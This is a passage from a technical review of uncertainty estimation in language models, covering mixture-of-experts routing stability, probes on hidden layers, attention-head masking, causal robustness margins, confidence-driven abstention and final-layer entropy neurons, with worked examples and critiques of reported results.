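Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with k = 2 and router logits of 2.00, 1.01, 1.00 and −0.50. The probabilities are 0.549, 0.204, 0.202 and 0.045, so the layer runs A and B, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a slight change in the token's vector raises C's logit by 0.02, to 1.02, the layer runs A and C instead. The weights are still 0.73 and 0.27, but the output jumps by 0.27 × [E_C(u) − E_B(u)]. The size of the jump depends on how different B and C are, even when the change in the token's vector is tiny, whereas a tiny change in the input to an ordinary MLP causes only a tiny change in the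 output.

The router selects the same experts as long as every logit moves by less than half the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest logits, as *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves. In the example, half the gap is only 0.005.

### Near ties and doubt about the answer

The router can be nearly tied even when the model's answer is not in doubt. If experts B and C compute the same thing for this token, switching between them does not change the output. The router can also choose by a wide margin when the model does not know the answer. For example, it may strongly favor the same two experts for the digits of every date, including dates the model does not know.

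*Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the entropy of the router's probabilities to measure routing uncertainty in image models. This entropy differs from the quantities discussed above. The table compares three sets of logits, with k = 2.

| Router logits | Entropy (bits) | Gap between second and third | Weight of second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
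| 2, 1.01, 1, −0.5 | 1.61 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 3, 3, −3, −3 | 1.02 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 8, 1.01, 1, −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In the second row, the entropy is fairly high but the selection is very stable. In the third, the entropy is almost zero and there is a near tie for second place, but a switch would barely matter because the second expert has so little weight.

*Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation* (2026) describes a near tie in which two experts' logits differed by two of the smallest steps the number format can represent. Swapping the experts changed the next-token distribution by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.0003 and left the predicted token the same. In a second case, one switch changed the selection at 13 of 336 routing decisions, and undoing it restored all 13 original selections.

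Near ties matter more during training, when their effects accumulate. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained the same small language models several times, changing only how processors divided the work, which slightly alters rounding errors. Early in training, the routing decisions that differed between runs were almost all near ties. By the end, the predictions of models with 16 experts differed about 80% as much as if the runs had started from different random weights. For a comparable network without experts, the figure was 12% at the same numerical precision. The differences between runs did not affect how well the models predicted new text.

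Xin also varied the number of experts. Near ties made up 2.7% of early routing decisions with 8 experts and 23% with 64, but the final predictions diverged by about the same amount in both cases. Xin attributes this to many small experts being largely interchangeable. Another possible reason is that the number of selected experts rose from 2 to 16, so each switch replaced a smaller part of the layer's output. The largest model had only 117 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

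### Why make only the routing uncertain

Li and Wicker's work grew out of *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis that Wicker supervised. Li added random noise to the token vectors in Granite, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters that uses 8 of 40 experts per token, and compared the experts selected with and without noise. Li measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in either. Replacing one expert out of eight gives 7/9, or 0.78. The ordinary router averaged 0.65, which corresponds to replacing between one and two of the eight.

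Li calls such routing brittle, but the noise was larger than its size in each coordinate suggests. In the later paper, the ordinary router has this similarity when the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5% of the average length of a token's vector. With 1,536 coordinates, the length of the whole noise vector is about 20% of that average (0.005 × √1536 ≈ 0.20).

A second experiment replaced the fixed selection with random sampling, one layer at a time. Experts with higher logits were more likely to be drawn. In most middle and later layers, mild randomness reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) with little effect on accuracy. In the first two layers, it made the model less accurate. These results suggested that it might help for a router to learn how much randomness to apply.

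Li and Wicker leave the experts' weights fixed mainly to save computing resources. The experts contain most of a model's parameters, whereas Granite's router has only 1,536 × 40 = 61,440 weights per layer. They also argue that randomising the router's weights represents doubt about a selection only indirectly, because the resulting spread in the logits is what matters. They therefore model the logits, or the selection itself, directly. This approach cannot represent uncertainty within the experts and, like an ensemble, cannot reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

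### A Gaussian over the router logits

In the first version of Variational Routing, a small network reads the token's vector and outputs a correction Δμ to the ordinary logits and a matrix L that describes their spread. A random sample of the logits is then

l = uW + Δμ(u) + L(u)ε

where ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise. The covariance of the logits is Σ = LLᵀ. A simpler variant treats the experts' logits as independent, so that Σ is diagonal. The training loss is

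task loss + (β/2) × (tr Σ + |Δμ|² − N − ln det Σ)

The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a prior centred on the ordinary logits, with a variance of 1 for each logit. It discourages large corrections and keeps the variance from shrinking to zero.

A simple approximation shows what the variance measures. If noise of variance σ² in one logit raises the expected task loss by cσ²/2, the total loss is lowest at

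σ² = β / (β + c)

With β = 0.1, the variance is 1 if the noise does no harm (c = 0) and 0.1 if c = 0.9. The router therefore learns a low variance where choosing different experts would hurt the prediction and a high variance where the experts are interchangeable. More training examples of the same kind add equally to both parts of the loss, so they do not shrink the variance as they would for a Bayesian posterior over weights. This makes it doubtful that the variance is epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense.

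At inference, the router draws 35 samples of the logits, averages their softmax probabilities and selects the k experts with the highest averages. Each token passes through only those k experts, and the model does not average its outputs over different routes. Li and Wicker accept this approximation because running the top k experts for every sample could activate many more experts.

Averaging does not reliably resolve near ties between experts. If the variance in the four-expert example were 1, as in the prior, the averages for B and C would be so close that a new set of 35 samples would reverse their order almost half the time. Any gain in stability more likely comes from the correction Δμ, which can widen the gap.

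### A learned temperature for each input

The second version outputs a single positive number for each token, the temperature T(u), and divides the ordinary logits by it:

p = softmax(uW / T(u))

The layer then draws k different experts at random according to these probabilities. As T approaches zero, the draw becomes the ordinary top-k selection. In the example, at T = 0.1, A is almost certain to be drawn first because its score is clearly the highest, but B and C are nearly tied, so B is then chosen over C only 52% of the time.

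The easiest way to reduce the task loss is often to make the temperature T very small, which would remove the randomness. Li and Wicker therefore add a penalty of −β ln T, but they report that T can still collapse without careful initialisation.

### Results on three language models

Li and Wicker tested both versions on Granite, Qwen1.5-MoE and the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-MoE. They fine-tuned each model on multiple-choice questions, then froze it and trained only the new networks, in the ten layers with the least stable routing. One baseline samples experts at a fixed temperature. Two others randomise the router's weights, one with Monte Carlo dropout and the other with SWAG, which samples from a Gaussian fitted to weights collected late in training. The table gives the ECE on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

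| Router | Granite | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.252 | 0.127 | 0.168 |
| Fixed temperature | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.146 |
| Dropout | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| SWAG | 0.041 | 0.098 | 0.140 |
| Gaussian, full covariance | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| Learned temperature | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.060 |

The paper's abstract lists four headline results. The first three are relative changes, and the stability and AUROC figures match results in Li's thesis.

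| Headline | Matching result | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Stability up 38% | Granite, similarity from 0.650 to 0.897 | At the same noise level, 9% for Qwen and 6% for DeepSeek |
| ECE down 94% | Granite, from 0.252 to 0.015 | 38% for DeepSeek on harder science questions |
| Out-of-distribution AUROC up 12% | Granite on medical questions, from 0.762 to 0.853 | 0.3% on easy science questions |
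| Under 1% extra computation | 0.67% for the learned temperature | 1.07% for the full Gaussian |

The calibration result is the most consistent. The full Gaussian reduced the ECE by about 94% in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and by at least 80% in all but two. But dropout in the router had already reduced it by 85% on Granite, and the remaining difference may be partly chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 500 questions, the size of the test set, and its predictions fall evenly into five bins with an accuracy of about 75%. Random variation alone would give it an ECE of about 0.03, and repeating the runs on the same questions would not remove this error.

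The comparison also lacks two useful baselines. The first would rescale the model's output logits, which is the remedy for overconfidence that takes the least compute. The fixed-temperature baseline changes the router's logits, not the output's. The second would train the correction Δμ without the noise. Without this second baseline, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from modelling uncertainty and how much from further training.

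Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by less than one percentage point with the full Gaussian, but on medical questions it fell from 55.0% to 49.4% for Granite and from 54.2% to 49.0% for Qwen. An engineer would have to weigh that loss against the better calibration.

### Which router signals detect unfamiliar questions

Li compared several uncertainty scores on Granite after fine-tuning it only on OpenBookQA. The table gives the AUROC for telling medical questions from familiar ones.

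| Router | Uncertainty score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Entropy of expert selection | 0.679 |
| Dropout | Variance of router logits | 0.786 |
| Full Gaussian | Entropy of expert selection | 0.692 |
| Full Gaussian | Variance of router logits | 0.844 |
| Learned temperature | Temperature | 0.512 |
| Ordinary | Entropy of the model's output | 0.762 |
| Full Gaussian | Entropy of the model's output | 0.853 |

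The variance of the router's logits was a much better signal than the entropy of its selection. Li and Wicker attribute this to the full covariance matrix, which captures correlations between experts. However, their score is the trace of that matrix, which sums the variances of the individual logits and omits the correlations. The diagonal Gaussian did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.835.

The learned temperature performed no better than chance, which Li attributes to its collapse during training. In the later paper, the temperature again scored 0.512, but the entropy of the selection probabilities after division by the temperature scored 0.834.

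The best router signal did no better than the output entropy of the same model. For this task, the modified router was more useful as a control point than as a separate readout point, because it improved the output's own uncertainty score. The task is fairly easy, since medical questions contain many words that elementary science questions do not. On easy science questions from another dataset, the variance of the logits had an AUROC of only 0.609. These tests measured how well the scores detect unfamiliar questions, not how well they detect wrong answers.

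### Larger models and free-form answers

Li and Wicker tested only models with up to 16 billion parameters, using questions with one-letter answers. They leave models above 70 billion parameters and longer text to future work.

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) studied free-form answers of up to 65 tokens from two models with ordinary routers, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE and the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Another language model labelled the false statements in the answers. Averaged over five datasets, router entropy detected answers with false statements with an AUROC of 0.565 on OLMoE and 0.327 on Gemma. An AUROC below 0.5 means that router entropy tended to be lower when Gemma's answers contained false statements.

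A measure of how evenly the model used its experts over the answer did better on Gemma, at 0.824, but reached only 0.599 on OLMoE. Part of this signal may reflect answer length, because a longer answer can involve more experts and has more chances to contain an error.

Fonseca and colleagues then trained a classifier on router signals together with measures from attention and hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.882 on OLMoE and 0.912 on Gemma. HaluNet, a detector that uses no router signals, scored 0.851 and 0.901 in the same tests. The router may add some information, but the two detectors also differ in their other inputs and in their design. Collecting the signals and running the classifier about tripled text generation time.

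## Confidence signals in hidden layers and attention heads

Fonseca and colleagues combined router signals with hidden states and attention measures, which exist in every transformer, including those without experts. Some researchers use such signals to estimate the model's uncertainty. Others look for the components that make the model confident by changing them and recording the effect on the output.

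### Training a probe at each layer

To find out where uncertainty is readable, researchers run a model on many inputs with its weights fixed and store the residual stream after every layer. Each input also needs a label, such as whether the model's answer was wrong. They then train a separate probe for each layer. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which turns the vector h from layer ℓ into a predicted probability of error:

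p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h_ℓ + b)))

Training adjusts only w and b. The AUROC on new inputs then shows how readable the label is at each depth.

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) did this for individual claims within longer answers. If a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901, the nationality is right but the year should be 1903. A reader given a single score for the sentence would not know which part to check.

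The labels came from the model's own consistency. For each of 20,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B wrote one main answer without random sampling and 20 more with it. A second language model split the main answer into claims and judged whether each of the 20 samples supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The uncertainty of a claim is

u = contradicting samples / (contradicting samples + supporting samples)

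If six samples contradict a claim, nine support it and five do not mention it, u is 6/15, or 0.4. For the AUROC, a claim counts as uncertain when u is at least 0.5.

| Layers of Qwen3-14B (40 in total) | AUROC of single-layer probes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.832–0.862 |
| 20 to 26 | 0.893–0.897 |
| 35 to 39 | 0.870–0.882 |

The AUROC rises and then falls with depth, but only modestly. Even the weakest early layer achieves 84% of the best layer's gain over chance (0.5). The differences among layers 20 to 26 are smaller than 0.007, the standard deviation of the full detector's AUROC over five training runs.

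The full detector combines layers 22, 24 and 26 and finds the boundaries of the claims itself. It had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.603 for the entropy of the output tokens. The detector has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on about 256,000 labelled claims, whereas entropy needs no training. But token entropy also has a weakness, because it rises whenever several wordings would fit. A model can split probability between "physicist" and "scientist" without being uncertain about Curie's profession.

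Samples can agree on a false claim. Five annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside references. Of the claims with u of at least 0.5, 22.3% were correct, and of the rest, 8.6% were wrong. Because most claims had a low u, that 8.6% amounts to about 147 of the 373 errors. The model therefore repeated roughly two fifths of the false claims fairly consistently, and a probe trained on these labels learns to give such claims low uncertainty. The detector still helped to find errors. When Zhang and colleagues discarded the 20% of claims with the highest scores, the share of false claims fell from 18.6% to 10.5%.

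### Why a peak is not a source

The probe does better at layer 24 than at layer 10 because the layers in between have moved information from other tokens or put it into a form that the probe can use more easily. With fixed weights, the vectors of all the tokens at layer 24 are a function of their vectors at layer 10, so they cannot contain any information about the input that layer 10 lacked. A peak around layer 24 therefore does not show that uncertainty arises there.

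Suppose a layer has two features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the model is uncertain exactly when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe on these features has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its weights. If the next layer computes the product of the two features, a linear probe there can reach an AUROC of 1. The conflict was already present in the first layer, and the next layer only made it detectable by a linear probe. The single-layer probes in *SPANUQ* are small neural networks, so they could learn such a product, but they have limited training data and use only the tokens of one claim.

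The decline after the peak is just as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Those layers may discard information about uncertainty or merely make it harder to decode.

A probe can also succeed by using something that correlates with uncertainty. Dates probably vary more between samples than nationalities do, and even the lowest layers can identify a date. This could account for much of the 0.832 at the bottom of the network. Ghosh and colleagues checked for such effects with a classifier that used only the words of the question, and it often did as well as the earliest informative probes. *SPANUQ* has no baseline classifier trained on the text alone, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

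Answer length is another possible shortcut. *U-Space* (2026), which tracks a model's uncertainty token by token in a low-dimensional part of its hidden states, cites recent evidence that length can be strongly associated with both uncertainty scores and correctness. If length alone separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80, a probe that reaches 0.82 may have learned little else. Researchers can test for this by using length as a baseline or by comparing only answers of similar length.

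Claims from the same answer should not appear in both the training and test data, because a probe could then recognise the topic. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by prompt. Researchers should also choose the best layer on separate data. If 40 layers were equally informative and their AUROCs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.007, the best would still exceed the average by about 0.015 by chance. Chance probably does not explain the peak in Qwen3-14B, though, because the high values occur in neighbouring layers.

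### Splitting the variance between layers

Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, located uncertainty without a probe. They used Monte Carlo dropout in BERT, an older type of transformer that classifies text instead of generating it, and divided the variance of the prediction between the layers. The calculation relies on the law of total variance. If h is the vector that the earlier layers pass to the later ones and y is the prediction, then

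Var(y) = E[Var(y | h)] + Var(E[y | h])

The first term is the variance from noise added after h, and the second is the variance from noise added before it. Repeating this split at earlier layers assigns each layer a share of the total variance.

The paper shows the result for two questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage.

| Part of the network | Share per layer, unanswerable question | Share per layer, answerable question |
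|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Layers 1 to 4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Layers 5 to 8 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Layers 9 to 11 | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| Output | 2.1% | 2.3% |

The paper does not label these figures as shares per layer, but they add up to 100% only if they are. If so, layers 9 to 11 account for 37.5% of the variance on the unanswerable question and 37.8% on the answerable one. Hossain and colleagues interpret the variance in the late layers as unresolved ambiguity on the unanswerable question and as confident reasoning on the answerable one, although the numbers are almost identical. The table covers only one question of each type and one random seed, which is too little data to show that the two types differ in general.

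The similarity is expected because the noise comes from dropout, not the question. The calculation measures how strongly noise added at each layer affects the output. If the final classifier relies heavily on layers 9 to 11, those layers will have a large share for almost any input. The percentages also don't show the total variance, which could differ between the two questions even when the shares do not. The researchers describe the split as diagnostic, not causal.

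*UAT-LITE* also uses dropout to change the attention. It measures how much each token's embedding varies under dropout, U, and multiplies attention scores by exp(−λU), where λ sets the strength of the effect. In the default version, all of a token's scores for other tokens shrink by the same factor. The softmax then spreads that token's attention more evenly, just as halving the logits spread the probabilities in the earlier example. The stated aim is to reduce the influence of unstable tokens, but this version does not directly reduce how much other tokens attend to them.

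*UAT-LITE* lowered BERT's average expected calibration error (ECE) over three datasets from 0.107 to 0.096. Ordinary dropout with the same number of forward passes did better, at 0.089, though two other dropout baselines did worse, at 0.101 and 0.116. Temperature scaling, which divides the output logits by one fitted number, reached 0.037 with almost no extra computation, while *UAT-LITE* took about 23 times as long as a normal forward pass. These results give little reason to think that the attention step improves calibration more than dropout alone.

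### Reading uncertainty from attention heads

Individual attention heads can also provide uncertainty signals. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites *Uncertainty-aware attention heads* (Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that these signals can be used to estimate uncertainty without training a separate detector.

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, use attention heads to separate noise from lack of knowledge when a model has to infer a task from a few examples in its prompt. To find the heads that carry information about the task, they first shuffle the examples' labels, which usually makes the model less accurate. They then replace one head's output with its average over correctly labelled prompts and measure the change in the probability of the right answer. They keep the heads with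 the largest average effect.

For a new prompt, the method sums the outputs of these heads and adds the result to the residual stream, which should strengthen the model's representation of the task. The entropy of the new prediction is the aleatoric estimate, on the assumption that any uncertainty left once the task is clear comes from the data. The epistemic estimate is the entropy of the original prediction minus the aleatoric estimate.

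Unlike the epistemic term in the ensemble formula, this estimate can be negative, because the method normally makes only one injection. If the original prediction gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9 and the injection lowers it to 0.8, the epistemic estimate is 0.47 − 0.72 = −0.25 bits.

To test the separation, Chung and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and varied one source of uncertainty at a time. Wrong labels in the examples should increase the aleatoric estimate, while rephrasing the final question and inserting special characters should increase the epistemic one. They report that their method was more reliable than existing ones. In preliminary experiments on synthetic data with an established method, such changes affected mainly one kind of uncertainty in large models but both kinds in small ones. Even a well-designed test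 may therefore not separate the two in every model.

These heads have a demonstrated effect on how the model performs the task. Whether any heads specifically control confidence requires a different experiment.

### Switching off heads linked to confident errors

Ren and colleagues tried to find the attention heads that cause overconfidence and switch them off. Their method, CoCHI, works on multiple-choice questions with four options. It sorts a model's answers into four classes by whether they are right and whether the chosen option has a probability of at least 0.5.

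| | Probability at least 0.5 | Probability below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | correct-high | correct-low |
| Wrong answer | wrong-high | wrong-low |

For each class, the method takes up to ten questions and attaches a gate to every attention head. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. With the model's weights frozen, an optimiser adjusts the gates to keep the model's own answers probable, including the wrong ones. The optimiser runs twice, once with a penalty that pushes the gates towards 0 and once with a penalty that pushes them towards 1.

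A head facilitates a class of answers if its gate ends above 0.5 under both the closing penalty and the opening penalty. Suppose one head's gate ends at 0.90 under the closing penalty and 0.95 under the opening penalty, while another's ends at 0.10 and 0.90. The model needs the first head for these answers but can give them without the second.

CoCHI selects heads to remove from those that facilitate wrong-high answers and those that do not facilitate correct-high answers. It ranks them by the larger of their two gate values and sets the outputs of the top few to zero for every question. Ren and colleagues recommend removing 6 to 8 heads, but they list settings of 8 for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They chose these numbers to minimise ECE while losing at most 1% in accuracy.

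The table compares CoCHI with temperature scaling on general knowledge (MMLU), medical exams (MedMCQA) and school science (SciQ). Temperature scaling does not change which answer is most probable, so it has the same accuracy as the unmodified model.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, CoCHI | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gemma | 66.5% | 67.3% | 0.066 | 0.060 |
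| | Llama | 60.1% | 61.2% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| | Mistral | 59.9% | 61.0% | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| MedMCQA | Gemma | 56.1% | 58.7% | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| | Llama | 57.5% | 57.7% | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| | Mistral | 48.7% | 48.5% | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| SciQ | Gemma | 91.7% | 93.5% | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| | Llama | 87.9% | 90.2% | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| | Mistral | 86.7% | 87.7% | 0.076 | 0.073 |

CoCHI had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all nine cases and almost never reduced accuracy. But in seven of the nine, the difference was smaller than the variation the paper reports for temperature scaling. Accuracy varied too, by as much as 11 percentage points for the masked Gemma on SciQ. CoCHI took about 70 seconds to set up for one model and dataset, compared with half a second for temperature scaling. Neither method noticeably slows the model afterwards.

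### Whether those heads cause overconfidence

The results for the separate classes raise doubts about the explanation. ECE equals one minus the average confidence in a group of only right answers, and the average confidence in a group of only wrong answers. On MMLU, masking mainly made the model more confident in answers that were already right, lowering the ECE of correct-low answers by 0.10. It lowered the ECE of wrong-high answers, its intended target, by less.

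The most direct test is to remove only the heads that facilitate wrong-high answers. On MMLU, this reduced Llama's accuracy to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and raised its ECE to 0.47. Many of these heads are evidently necessary for right answers too. The gates may have identified heads required for any multiple-choice question, such as those that connect an answer to its letter.

A random mask "matched in size" had a similar effect, with an accuracy of 21% and an ECE of 0.43. Removing ten of 1,024 heads at random would rarely lower a model's accuracy to chance, so this mask probably matched one of the larger masks in the comparison. A better control would remove ten random heads many times and compare the best of those sets with CoCHI's, since CoCHI also searched for the setting with the lowest ECE. It would also replace the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros.

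The selected heads are therefore control points, but the experiments do not show that they cause the model's overconfident errors. The search also excludes the MLP layers, including the final-layer neurons that raise or lower confidence.

### The smallest change that alters an answer

In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026), Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues alter a model's internal state, rather than removing components, and measure the smallest alteration that changes its answer. They call the size of this alteration the causal robustness margin and expect it to be small when the model is uncertain.

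The direction of the push comes from the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates from an intermediate layer which words the model is ready to produce. For each layer ℓ, it uses a matrix J that describes the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final vector. The estimated word probabilities are

softmax(W · LN(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The method applies the lens to the last ten layers just before the answer begins, and takes the token that has the highest probability in the most layers. It then pushes the residual stream along that token's direction v at all ten layers:

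new h_ℓ = h_ℓ + α |h_ℓ| v_ℓ / |v_ℓ|

At α = 0.1, each push is one tenth as long as the vector it changes. If the ten pushes point in similar directions and later layers do not counteract them, their sum is about as long as the original vector. The researchers try values of α from 0.01 to 0.50, pushing both toward and away from the token. The margin α* is the smallest value that changes the meaning of the answer.

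A simplified case shows how the margin relates to the output. Suppose the push reduces the logit lead of the top answer over the runner-up at a constant rate. Then

α* = lead / rate

A lead of 2 and a rate of 20 give a margin of 0.1. If the rate were the same for every question, ranking answers by margin would give the same order as ranking them by lead, which requires only the logits. The margin can add information only if answers with the same lead differ in how sensitive they are to the push.

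Komanduri and colleagues tested this on three models and five sets of questions. The table compares how well the margin and the average entropy of the output tokens detect wrong answers, measured by AUROC.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, margin | Llama, entropy | Qwen2.5-7B, margin | Qwen, entropy | Gemma-3-12B, margin | Gemma, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.834 | 0.751 | 0.823 | 0.711 | 0.783 |
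| PopQA | 0.670 | 0.817 | 0.736 | 0.805 | 0.697 | 0.829 |
| SciQ | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.654 | 0.730 |
| MedQA | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.624 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.641 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.577 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.508 |

Entropy did better in 11 of the 15 cases. The margin beat entropy most clearly on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but even there it was not much better than chance. Larger margins generally went with lower entropy, though the correlation varied widely and was weak on TruthfulQA.

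The two signals can still complement each other. Adding the margin to entropy in a simple classifier raised the AUROC in 11 cases, by up to 0.067, and lowered it in four, including all three on MedQA. Adding it to the agreement between ten sampled answers helped in every case, perhaps partly because the margin contains some of the same information as entropy. For Gemma on TriviaQA, agreement and the margin together reached 0.752, below the 0.783 of entropy alone. The margin also takes a lot of compute, since the search can require up to 100 extra answers per question.

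The researchers also tested whether learning facts changes the margin. They trained the models on facts about some of the people and things in PopQA and left out others as a control. Llama's accuracy on the trained subjects rose from 11.1% to 55.4%, and its average margin on them rose from 0.042 to 0.060. On the control subjects, the margin fell from 0.043 to 0.037. This is fairly good evidence that learning a fact makes Llama's answer harder to change. In Qwen, the average margin rose by 0.018 on the trained subjects but also by 0.016 on the controls, so most of the increase was a general effect of the training.

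### From internal confidence to abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied how a model's internal confidence affects whether it declines to answer. The study had four phases and used questions with four options.

1. The model has to choose an answer. The researchers record its confidence from the option probabilities and from its own statements.
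2. The model sees the same questions with an additional option to abstain.
3. The researchers repeat the second phase while steering the model's activations.
4. The model gets an explicit threshold and has to answer only if its confidence is higher.

Measuring confidence in the first phase keeps the option to abstain from affecting it. Even if this confidence predicts when the model abstains in the second phase, a third factor, such as difficult wording, could cause both. Steering tests for a causal link by changing the internal signal while the question stays the same. Komanduri and colleagues report that internal representations of confidence can influence whether the model abstains.

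Steering can also damage a model's processing in general, and a damaged model might abstain more often because it can no longer find an answer. A convincing test would therefore steer toward both lower and higher confidence, since higher confidence should reduce abstention, and would compare the results with those from random steering vectors of the same length.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the decision with a threshold T and a policy temperature τ, which sets how strictly the model follows the threshold. One simple rule of this kind, with c for confidence, is

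probability of answering = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − T)/τ))

With a confidence of 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 and τ = 0.1, the model answers 73% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers this to 27%. With τ = 1, the model answers about half the time at either threshold, because its confidence barely affects the decision. Two models can therefore have equally good internal confidence and abstain at very different rates. We cannot tell from the hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis reports whether a model has a poor confidence signal or a low threshold.

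### Shared or separate circuits

The same components might determine both what a model answers and how confident it is. For example, if a model recalls three possible birth years about equally strongly, its recall produces both the answer and the spread of probabilities. *SCIURus*, a 2025 paper by Teplica and colleagues, supports this idea. According to a summary by Komanduri and colleagues, it used probe signals to show that the components related to uncertainty overlap with those related to factuality.

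Ren and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues that apparently found something different: dedicated circuits, largely independent of whether the answer is right, control the confidence that models express in words. The findings are compatible if the two papers measured different things. A model generates a statement such as "I am 90% sure" as additional text, and that computation could make little use of the probabilities behind the answer. The results of Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a difference, since verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers much less well than agreement between samples did.

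If the same circuits recall facts and determine confidence, removing components would be a limited fix because it would also change the model's answers. This happened when Ren and colleagues removed all the heads that facilitate confident errors.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

The most informative layers differ between models. Zhang and colleagues trained a new detector for each of five models and chose its layers by experiment.

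| Model | Layers used | Relative depth | AUROC of full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 to 16 of 32 | 38–50% | 0.908 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 to 22 of 36 | 50–61% | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22 to 26 of 40 | 55–65% | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 to 26 of 36 | 61–72% | 0.944 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 to 38 of 48 | 63–79% | 0.936 |

The training procedure worked well on all five models, but an engineer could not copy the layer numbers, or even the relative depth, from one model to another. The trained detector cannot be reused on another model either, because models differ in the size and meaning of their hidden vectors. Training a new one takes three to nine hours on a GPU, in addition to sampling and judging the labelled answers.

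There is weaker evidence that probes transfer to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that a probe kept its performance on "held-out domain slices", but the result they cite compares biographies of more and less famous people, and the training data also included biographies. The AUROC was 0.953 for the most famous group and 0.937 for the least famous. This shows that the probe works on obscure subjects, but not that it works on a new kind of text.

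Ren and colleagues selected heads using examples from each dataset. They kept the number of masked heads the same across datasets but report no test in which heads chosen on one dataset are masked on another. If masking heads chosen on general-knowledge questions also improved calibration on medical exams, that would be stronger evidence that those heads affect confidence in general.

*UAT-LITE* reduced ECE by an average of 32% across several BERT-type models, but its benefit shrank or reversed for some very small and very large ones. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that generate text.

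The causal robustness margin needs no trained detector, and on average it was larger for right answers than for wrong ones in every combination of model and dataset. But its scale changes with the task. Llama's wrong answers on TruthfulQA had an average margin of 0.137, higher than the average for its right answers on PopQA (0.127), SciQ (0.112) or MedQA (0.058). A threshold that accepts most of the right answers on medical questions would also accept many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so an engineer would need labelled answers from each new task to set a threshold for that task.

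## Final-layer neurons that raise or lower confidence

The last MLP layer of many language models contains a few neurons that mainly affect confidence. Ren and colleagues left this layer out of their search. When one of these neurons becomes more active, the model usually spreads its probability over more tokens, but the most probable token almost always stays the same. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) named them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work, and later studies build on its explanation.

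### Shrinking every logit

A neuron has an activation n, which depends on the input, and a fixed vector of output weights w. It adds n times w to the residual stream. If a is the sum of everything else in the stream, the final vector is

h = a + n w

The last normalisation subtracts the mean of this vector, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and offset β (the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero):

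LN(h) = γ (h − mean(h)) / √(Var(h) + ε) + β

The unembedding matrix W then produces the logits, W · LN(h).

Most last-layer neurons change the prediction because W turns their output into higher logits for some tokens than for others. Entropy neurons write to directions that W turns into almost no change in the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions in GPT-2 Small with a singular value decomposition of W, which gives 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each direction's singular value measures how far the logits move when the stream moves one unit along it. The values drop sharply to almost zero at about the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions, which the researchers call an effective null space, have almost no direct effect on the logits.

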